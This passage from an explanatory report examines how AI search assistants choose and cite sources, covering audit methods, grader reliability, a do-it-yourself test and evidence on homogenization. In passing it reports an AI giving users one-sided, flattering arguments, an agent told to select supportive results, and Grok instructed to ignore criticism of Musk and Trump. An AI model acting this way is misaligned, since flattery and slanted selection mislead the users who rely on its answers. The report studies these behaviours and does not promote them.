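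The two studies of AI Overviews used Google's ordinary results as a substitute for the rejected pages. Much of the apparent disagreement between them disappears when the overviews' sources are compared with only the top few results. Xu and colleagues found that the cited sites were more credible on average than the first page of results (0.73 versus 0.61), partly because half of the first page's links went to social media and similar sites. In the same study, the top three results alone were slightly more credible than the overviews' sources (0.753 versus 0.736). That is closer to what Agnoli and colleagues found, which was that the cited pages did slightly worse than the top five results on four of six criteria.

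In the health study, the overviews cited only 44.4% of the pages in Google's top five. They cited commercial publishers such as WebMD and Healthline more often, and health services and academic hospitals less often. That is a reasonable sign that better sources were available, but a high Google ranking doesn't make a page the right one to cite. Jin and colleagues found that only 16% of the sources GPT-5 cited were in Google's first five pages of results, although GPT-5 had the best sources in their test. Low overlap with Google doesn't guarantee quality either, since Gemini 3 Pro had the next lowest, at 21%, and came eighth in the same test.

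Developer interfaces sometimes list the rejected pages, which the assistant retrieved but did not cite. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of product recommendations, OpenAI's interface returned an average of 37 pages per answer, of which about three were cited, so an auditor could score all 37. Similar-looking data from the consumer product can be misleading. *Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO* (2026) collected ChatGPT answers that came with a separate list of search results. Only five of the 604 pages that ChatGPT credited were among the 1,481 pages in those lists, so treating the other 1,476 as rejected pages would have been a mistake.

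### How far to trust the graders

All these audits use software, usually a language model, for most of the grading because people can't read tens of thousands of pages. The table shows how the researchers checked the software's grading.

| Audit | What people checked | How well the grader did |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | 45 pages, graded by two students | Average error of 0.37 to 0.91 points on a five-point scale |
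| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | 100 judgements of support | Correlation of 0.62 with people |
| Onweller and colleagues | 50 to 100 judgements of support | No figure given |
| Xu and colleagues | 100 judgements of support | Agreed with people on 98 |
| Agnoli and colleagues | 100 judgements of support | Agreed with people on 81 |

Random mistakes tend to cancel out across thousands of pages, but a grader that is consistently too harsh or too generous will distort the average however many pages it scores. The largest error in Jin and colleagues' check was for freshness, at 0.91 points, which is more than the 0.68-point gap between the best and worst systems. They also seem to have measured the errors on the same 45 pages they used to tune the grader, so it may do worse on new ones.

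A model may also favour its own style of writing. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues used GPT-5 as their default grader, and GPT-5's deep research mode did best on most measures. That doesn't prove bias, but a second grader from another company would have been a useful check.

Auditors can correct for a grader's known errors. In Agnoli and colleagues' sample of 100 statements, people judged 67 supported and 33 unsupported. The grader accepted 51 of the 67 (76.1%) and wrongly accepted 3 of the 33 (9.1%). If s is the true share of supported statements, the grader should accept

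0.761 × s + 0.091 × (1 − s).

The software accepted 47.1% of statements in the full study, so s = (0.471 − 0.091) ÷ (0.761 − 0.091), which gives the estimate of about 56.7%. Because the correction depends on only 100 hand-checked statements, the true figure could plausibly lie between 45% and 69%. Checking a few hundred more statements by hand would improve the estimate more than having the software grade thousands more.

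### Developer interfaces and consumer products

Researchers often test a model through its developer interface because this is quicker and gives cleaner data, but the results may not describe the product that people use. In a study reported in October 2026, Jiang and colleagues compared ChatGPT's website with OpenAI's developer interface, using the same 80 questions and 20 runs of each. With GPT-5.5, the citations from the developer interface included only 13.0% of the pages and 23.9% of the websites that ChatGPT cited. Even when the researchers added every page the interface had retrieved and five pages of Google results, they found only 26.2% of the pages ChatGPT cited.

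Chance explains some of this gap, since ChatGPT's own searches vary a lot from run to run. Combining 20 runs on each side should have reduced the effect of this variation, though. Jiang and colleagues also counted some supporting pages that ChatGPT doesn't display separately.

Other comparisons support this. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) compared the pages that the chat product and the developer interface cited on a set of questions about social bias. Of all the pages cited by either version, the chat product cited 72% and the developer interface cited 31%, so only about 3% were cited by both.

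The kind of source can also change. The audit of product recommendations found that ChatGPT's website relied mainly on editorial and review sites, while the developer interface drew more on manufacturers and brands. An auditor who used only the developer interface could wrongly conclude that ChatGPT's users mostly got advice from sellers.

These differences are hard to remove by choosing the right model. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of mental health information, reports that none of the three developers it covered discloses which model version people get when they use the free product without logging in. The model can also change while auditors are testing the website directly. In two of Jiang and colleagues' sessions, ChatGPT switched to a different model without notice, after 14 and 16 runs. Auditors should therefore record the date of each answer and, where they can, the model behind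 it.

The audits by Xu, Agnoli, Narayanan Venkit and their colleagues describe consumer products as they were at the time. Onweller and colleagues ran models inside their own research agent, so their figures are better evidence about the models than about ChatGPT or Claude as people use them.

### A test that a reader can run

A small test with supplied pages avoids several of these problems because the tester knows which pages are sound. It also measures how often an assistant wrongly excludes sound pages, which most experiments with planted pages don't.

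Start by writing 20 questions about invented places or organisations, so that the assistant can't answer from memory. For each question, write one sound page and one unsound page, and make sure the text reveals which is which. For example, the question might be how many people visited an invented museum last year. The sound page has a total of 41,200 and monthly figures that add up to it. The unsound page has a total of 58,000, but its monthly figures add up to much less. Then make four versions of each question:

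- Plain: the sound page carries a well-known publisher's name, and the unsound page carries an unknown one.
- Swapped: the text is the same, but the two pages exchange names.
- Copied: the plain version also includes three rewordings of the unsound page, each with a different name.
- Obscure: only the sound page answers the question, and it carries an unknown publisher's name. The other pages are irrelevant.

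The right answer is 41,200 in every version, because the assistant can check each total by adding up the monthly figures.

Turn off web search and memory, open a new chat for each run, shuffle the pages and ask the question neutrally. Keep the pages private, since some put a real publisher's name on invented text. Five runs of each version make 400 runs, or 100 per version. Then calculate:

- false trust rate = runs in which the assistant presents the unsound page's answer as fact ÷ runs with an unsound page
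- wrongful exclusion rate = runs in which the assistant doesn't give the sound page's answer ÷ runs with a sound page

A run can count as both errors, because an assistant that answers 58,000 has also failed to use the sound page. The table gives invented results for two assistants.

| Version | Assistant A: false trust | Assistant A: wrongful exclusion | Assistant B: false trust | Assistant B: wrongful exclusion |
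|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4 of 100 | 6 of 100 | 1 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
| Swapped | 30 of 100 | 34 of 100 | 8 of 100 | 32 of 100 |
| Copied | 22 of 100 | 25 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 12 of 100 |
| Obscure | – | 5 of 100 | – | 55 of 100 |
| All | 56 of 300 (18.7%) | 70 of 400 (17.5%) | 12 of 300 (4.0%) | 104 of 400 (26.0%) |

Reporting only false trust would make B look far safer than A and hide the fact that B ignored the obscure page in more than half of the runs where nothing else answered the question. Swapping the names raised A's false trust by 26 percentage points and adding copies raised it by 18, so A relies too much on names and repetition. Copies have little effect on B, but it seems to ignore publishers it doesn't recognise.

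Which assistant is better depends on how harmful each kind of error is, as does the threshold for excluding a page. If false trust is four times as bad as wrongful exclusion, the total loss is 4 × 56 + 70 = 294 for A and 4 × 12 + 104 = 152 for B, so B is better. If wrongful exclusion is four times as bad as false trust, the loss is 56 + 4 × 70 = 336 for A and 12 + 4 × 104 = 428 for B, so A is better.

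Five runs of one question will often give the same result, so 100 runs provide less information than 100 separate questions would. Comparing the versions question by question is safer. If the copies made no difference and each question's error rate was equally likely to rise or fall, the error rate would rise on 15 or more of the 20 questions only about 2% of the time.

Supplying the pages tests the assistant's judgement but not its search. An auditor can test both by choosing real questions for which the best source is already known and running each one 20 times in the ordinary product. Suppose the assistant cites a particular trial in only six of the 20 runs. If the tool also provides a reliable list of everything the search returned, the auditor can check how often the trial appears there. If it appears in 18 runs, the search is usually finding the trial, but the assistant is often leaving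 it out. If it appears in only seven, the main problem is the search.

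## What happens when many people rely on the same source judgements

Two assistants can do equally well in an audit and still affect the public very differently. One might mislead a few users on every question, while the other misleads all its users on a few questions. The second pattern becomes more likely when millions of people get their sources through the same filter. Researchers use the word homogenization for a fall in the variety of sources, answers or beliefs across many users, and the evidence differs for each:

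- **Fewer sources.** Researchers have measured how unevenly assistants spread their citations, but mostly at a single point in time, so they can't show whether AI has made the problem worse.
- **More similar answers.** Researchers have measured this too, with mixed results.
- **More similar beliefs.** A few experiments have measured how talking to an AI changes people's opinions or choices. The claim that shared source judgements make whole populations think alike is still an inference.

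Relying on the same sources doesn't guarantee that assistants will give the same answers or that readers will reach the same conclusions. If every assistant cited only a 90-patient trial of a herbal extract, their answers could still differ on whether the trial's twelve weeks were long enough. People who read identical answers could also disagree about whether to take the extract.

### Measuring concentration

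Suppose five sites receive 50%, 20%, 10%, 10% and 10% of an assistant's citations. The effective number of sources is the number of equally cited sites that would be just as concentrated:

effective number = 1 ÷ (the sum of the squared shares) = 1 ÷ (0.5² + 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1² + 0.1²) = 1 ÷ 0.32 ≈ 3.1.

The five sites therefore count as about 3.1 equal ones. Economists call the sum, 0.32 here, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index. A related measure, Hill–Shannon diversity, gives more weight to rarely cited sites, so the same five count as about 3.9.

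Many studies report the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every site gets the same number of citations and close to 1 when one of many sites gets nearly all of them. It is 0.36 for these five sites. If the assistant also cited five more sites very rarely, the coefficient would rise to about 0.68, while the effective number would stay at about 3.1. The Gini coefficient can therefore rise because an assistant cites more sites.

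### Shared and independent errors

Suppose 1,000 users each face a 10% chance that their assistant makes a wrong source judgement and so gets a yes-or-no question wrong. If the errors are independent, about 100 users get a wrong answer, and rarely fewer than 80 or more than 120. If all the users rely on the same judgement, there is a 10% chance that all 1,000 get a wrong answer and a 90% chance that none do. The average is 100 in both cases, so sharing a judgement doesn't make any one user more likely to get a wrong answer.

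Sharing a source filter makes errors harder to notice. A misled user who compares answers with one other user has a 90% chance of finding a disagreement if their errors are independent, but no chance if everyone uses the same filter.

The same problem affects anyone who asks several assistants. The majority of three independent assistants is wrong only when at least two of them are:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8%.

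If the three assistants share a filter, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, and the user may trust the answer more because all three agree. This is the same false corroboration that can occur among web pages. If the assistants share a judgement on half the questions and judge independently on the rest, the majority is wrong 6.4% of the time.

In practice, models' errors are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time in one dataset and 60% in another, about double the baseline or more. More accurate models tended to agree on errors more often. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, compared with 90.5%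 for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. Part of the shortfall came from including weaker models in the vote.

These tests measured answers, not source judgements. But models also largely agree on which sources to prefer, so their source errors probably overlap too.

### When a better algorithm makes a group worse off

Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that this can do harm under normal conditions, even when the algorithm is more accurate than what it replaces. In the paper's model, two firms each hire one candidate from the same pool. Each firm can use its own ranking or a more accurate one that both can buy. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked remaining candidate on the ranking it uses.

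Suppose two firms take turns to hire one candidate each from a pool of three, worth 2, 1 and 0. Each firm's own ranking puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, and a shared algorithm does so 60% of the time. (The example uses the Mallows model, a standard formula in which rankings are less likely the further they are from the true order.) Whatever the other firm does, a firm hires better candidates on average by using the algorithm. But when both firms use it, the candidates they hire are worth 2.47 in total on average, compared with 2.48 when both use their own rankings. This is because the second firm has to take the runner-up from the same ranking, which may be wrong, when its own ranking would have provided an independent judgement.

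The loss in this example is under 1%. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) studied a more general version with any number of firms and rankings. They proved that if each firm makes the best choice for itself, given what the others do, the total value of the people they hire is at least half the best possible total. This holds as long as every ranking is more likely to put two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. If rankings can break that condition badly enough, there is no limit on the loss.

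The hiring model doesn't fit ordinary reading very well, because only one firm can hire a given person but any number of people can read the same trial. It fits better when users need to divide up work. If 20 laboratories ask the same assistant which plant extract to study next, they may all test one extract and leave the others untested. For most users, the simpler problem of shared errors matters more.

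### Whether assistants cite fewer sources

*News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) covers 24,069 conversations between people and AI search models from March to May 2025. About 9% of the 366,087 citations went to news outlets. The effective numbers in the table are calculated from Yang's published shares for the top 20 outlets.

| News citations | OpenAI | Google | Perplexity |
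|---|---|---|---|
| Outlets cited | 707 | 881 | 1,430 |
| Share going to the top 20 outlets | 67.3% | 31.9% | 28.5% |
| Gini coefficient | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Effective number of outlets | About 12 | At least 80 | At least 90 |
| Share of rated citations going to high-quality outlets | 96.2% | 92.2% | 89.7% |

OpenAI's models cited 707 outlets, but their citations were as concentrated as if they had cited about 12 outlets equally. Reuters received 22.8% of their news citations. OpenAI's models also had the highest share of citations to high-quality outlets, so forcing them to spread their citations more widely could have lowered the quality of their sources.

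Models from the same company cited very similar outlets, with similarity scores of 0.82 to 0.99 out of 1. Models from different companies scored only 0.11 to 0.58. Each company's users therefore saw a different narrow selection of news, and someone who used two companies' assistants would have seen more variety. Yang couldn't identify the cause of these patterns, though licensing deals and blocked crawlers may explain some of them.

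Citations were still concentrated in early 2026. *Don't Measure Once* (2026) found Gini coefficients ranging from 0.67 for Perplexity to 0.78 for Google's AI Mode. It covered all kinds of websites and used commercial questions, so its figures can't show whether concentration has risen since Yang's study.

A model might cite certain sources more often because it prefers them or because its search tool finds them more often. To separate the two, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed searching from the task in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*. They used the real titles and abstracts of 120 source papers on one machine learning topic, but invented the authors, changed the years at random and hid the citation counts. Eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each wrote 120 short papers. For each one, the model saw 30 of the source papers, chosen at random, and could cite at most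 ten.

If the models had chosen at random, the 12 most-cited papers would have received 15.6% of the citations. They received between 23.3% and 30.2%, depending on the model. Each model's citations were as concentrated as if it had divided them equally among 64 to 83 papers, whereas the equivalent number for random choice is 110. Each model was shown every paper about 30 times but never cited some of them, with the number of uncited papers ranging from 2 to 20 across models.

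The models largely favoured the same papers. Their preferences had an average correlation of 0.63 to 0.70 between models from different companies and 0.77 to 0.83 between models from the same company. The models tended to prefer work on core methods and theory to applied work. Rewording the abstracts hardly changed GPT-5 mini's preferences, so it was mostly responding to the abstracts' content. The invented names and years carried no information but still explained about 5% of the variation in its choices.

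Eight experts completed 53 of the same tasks and showed no detectable shared preference. This doesn't prove that the models chose badly, because nobody established which papers deserved to be cited, and one expert completed many of the tasks. In trial runs without the ten-citation limit, the models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers and did not concentrate their citations detectably more than random choice would.

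### Whether answers are becoming more alike

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, measured how much models' answers vary. They had 27 models write about 155 topics, split the 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims and grouped the claims that meant the same thing. They used Hill–Shannon diversity to calculate an effective number of different claims per topic. GPT-5 scored highest of the models, at 2,621. The top 40 Google results scored at least 3,110, or 18.7% more.

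In most model families, newer versions gave more varied answers than older ones, a better trend than the comparison with Google suggests. Giving models web pages to draw on also increased variety, which is encouraging for research assistants. However, larger models gave less varied answers than smaller ones.

The benefit of web pages was larger for countries on which the search results were more varied, such as the United States. For five of the eight countries that Wright and colleagues compared, the models' claims reflected English-language Wikipedia more than Wikipedia in the local language.

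These scores need careful interpretation because a false claim adds as much variety as a true one. The Google figure also describes what a search makes available rather than what one reader learns, since few people read 40 pages on a topic.

The best evidence against homogenization comes from data analysis. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Code and Codex, two AI agents that write and run programs, to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Each agent did this 20 times, using data that 73 teams of researchers had already analysed. Claude Code produced 1,058 estimates, compared with 359 from Codex and 342 from a sample of 20 human teams. Both agents' estimates were broadly similar to the researchers'.

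Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that Codex's methods were as varied as the human teams' and that Claude Code's were more varied. Their figures support the claim about Claude Code better than the one about Codex. On a scale where 1 means identical methods, the typical similarity between two of Codex's analyses was 0.70, compared with about 0.45 for both Claude Code and the human teams. The agents received the data they needed, so the study provides little evidence about whether they would choose the same sources.

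Varied methods didn't guarantee independent conclusions. When the researchers told Claude Code to select results that supported the hypothesis, the share of its runs that endorsed the hypothesis rose from 10% to 90%, but the estimates hardly changed. One instruction from a developer could similarly push all users' answers in the same direction, even if the evidence behind them remained varied.

Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, simulated 100 researchers to examine when uniform advice does harm. Each researcher looked for the best combination of 20 yes-or-no decisions. An AI system could advise them on ten of these, and it told everyone to copy whichever researcher was doing best at the time. This reduced the variety of approaches by 25% on average.

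In the simulation, uniform advice improved the final results only when ten of the decisions were largely separate from the other ten and the researchers used the AI moderately and had limited expertise of their own. In many other cases, early gains shrank or turned into losses because everyone settled on one approach too soon. The advice was uniform by design, so the results don't show how uniform real assistants' advice is.

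### Whether people's beliefs are becoming more alike

The most direct evidence comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), which asked 1,500 people to make decisions about topics such as investments, stock market forecasts and public policy. Each person first said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with an AI, which gave 63% more arguments for the user's side than against it. Even so, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together if they talked to the AI than if they didn't.

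The AI made people's choices more alike. It also raised accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks that had a right answer, so at least some of the convergence was probably towards the right answers. Of 249 researchers who predicted the effect on people's choices, 82.3% expected the AI to make them less alike.

Other studies show that AI can change people's minds, but they don't show that it makes people agree with each other. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), 44% of American participants who discussed political issues with a model said it had changed their views. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), people agreed with the AI more often after seeing its answer. On fact-checking questions, their beliefs also moved towards the ends of the scale.

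*Doom Researching* (2026) cites a review of 19 studies that found AI use had a small homogenizing effect, which was stronger when the task left less room for different ideas. It also cites an analysis of real conversations with GPT models that found diversity fell after some new releases but rose in other periods. The effect may depend on who is using the AI. In the simulations in *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), the AI influenced a group's collective opinion more when its members were already alike.

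None of these experiments varied which sources the AI relied on. A direct test would give everyone in one group an assistant with the same source filter, give people in another group assistants with different filters, and compare how much opinions varied within each group.

### Why uniformity is sometimes harmless or useful

Attention was concentrated on a few sources long before AI. Yang cites earlier audits which found that ordinary search engines also favour a small number of popular news outlets. Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026), in *Narrowing the Horizon*, note that mass media also influenced which issues the public considered important. The fair comparison is therefore with what people would otherwise have read, not with equal attention to every source. Unlike newspaper readers, who know which paper they have chosen, an assistant's users may not know which outlets it favours.

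A shared filter can also be better than the judgements it replaces. If it errs 2% of the time instead of 10%, it misleads an average of 20 in 1,000 users instead of 100. That is slightly better than a majority vote of three independent assistants that each err 10% of the time. A developer can correct a shared error for every user at once, as xAI did when it removed Grok's instruction to ignore criticism of Musk and Trump.

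When people give up the same falsehood, their beliefs become more alike but also more accurate. *Just the Facts* (2026) examines how conversations with AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), people with access to a personalized AI chose to follow people whose beliefs were more accurate.

On some judgements, nobody benefits when assistants differ. Every assistant should refuse to count the retracted trial as evidence that the herbal extract works.

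Adding variety can also create false balance by making a fringe view look as well supported as the consensus. In 2020, an assistant could have increased its effective number of sources by adding to every answer a page that blamed 5G masts for COVID-19, but the answers would have been worse. Variety helps most when the added sources have evidence of their own.

### Remedies and their costs

Someone who asks several assistants can accept lower accuracy from each if their errors are independent. If three such assistants are each wrong 20% of the time, their majority answer is wrong 10.4% of the time, about as often as one assistant with a 10% error rate. If each is wrong more than 20% of the time, the user is better off with that single assistant.

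In practice, mixing models helps less because their errors overlap. In the study by Alemohammad and colleagues, mixing all 11 models equally removed only 28% of the excess concentration in citations. The best mixture removed about 45%, compared with about 40% for the least concentrated model alone. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), the errors in different small models' numerical estimates had an average correlation of 0.83, and none of the thousands of mixed teams did significantly better than the best single-model team.

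Choosing models for their differences works better. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared varied groups of models with other groups of similar ability. By majority vote, the varied groups gave fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks and more right answers on nine. The exception was Humanity's Last Exam, where they left 5.5 more questions per 100 unanswered, giving 4.3 fewer wrong answers and 1.2 fewer right ones. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) gives an example in which a varied group averaging 72% accuracy answered a question correctly, while a more uniform group averaging 81% got it wrong.

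Changing the search tool may add more variety than changing the model. Allaham and Diakopoulos audited four engines and found that they cited almost entirely different pages, although some of the difference was due to chance. Changing the search tool takes extra time, and a worse one will also bring in more poor pages.

Companies could train models on different material. In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel and West (2025) divided a fixed amount of text among one, two, four or 16 small models, then repeatedly retrained them on their own combined output. A single model predicted real text best at first, but over ten rounds the group of four did best. A company competing for users now may not want to accept lower accuracy at first in exchange for higher accuracy later.

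Peter and colleagues found that specialized models can also help preserve a wider range of proposed solutions to climate change. Their method measures how often models mention each solution, so it can't show whether the extra solutions are any good.

When two sources seem equally good, an assistant could choose between them at random. If one is wrong, about half of the users would see it instead of all or none, and users who compared answers could discover the problem. Choosing at random doesn't lower average accuracy if the sources are equally good, but it does if the assistant has misjudged one of them.

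In the simulation by Fazelpour and colleagues, copying a random researcher from the top 10%, instead of the single best one, didn't solve the main problem. It helped only when the AI's ten decisions were largely separate from the rest. Tailoring the advice to each researcher helped in a wider range of cases. But unlike any real assistant, the simulated AI always identified the single change that would help each researcher most.

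**Letting users set their own preferences** spreads out the errors, but users may choose worse sources than the assistant would. For example, a user's choices might raise their risk of a wrong source judgement from 10% to 20%, even though the error would no longer reach everybody else. Users may not notice that their sources are worse. In Yang's data, people's choices between two answers had no significant relationship to the quality of the news outlets cited.

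An assistant could always include the best source that disagrees with the majority. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 readers each ask a different question and the majority view is wrong on 50 of them. Suppose also that seeing the minority view changes a reader's mind 30% of the time when that view is right and 5% of the time when it is wrong. Including that source would then correct 50 × 0.3 = 15 readers and mislead 950 × 0.05 = 47.5, on average.

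The result changes if the assistant includes the minority view only when that view has evidence of its own. If it does for all 50 questions on which the minority is right and for 150 of the others, including it still corrects 15 readers but misleads only 150 × 0.05 = 7.5. In April 2020, this rule would have included the aerosol scientists, who could cite the choir outbreak, and excluded the 5G theory.

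The assistant should also state how much evidence each side has. Triedman and Shmatikov found that one dissenting argument can sharply shift a model's stance, so the minority source could otherwise have too much influence on both the assistant and the reader.
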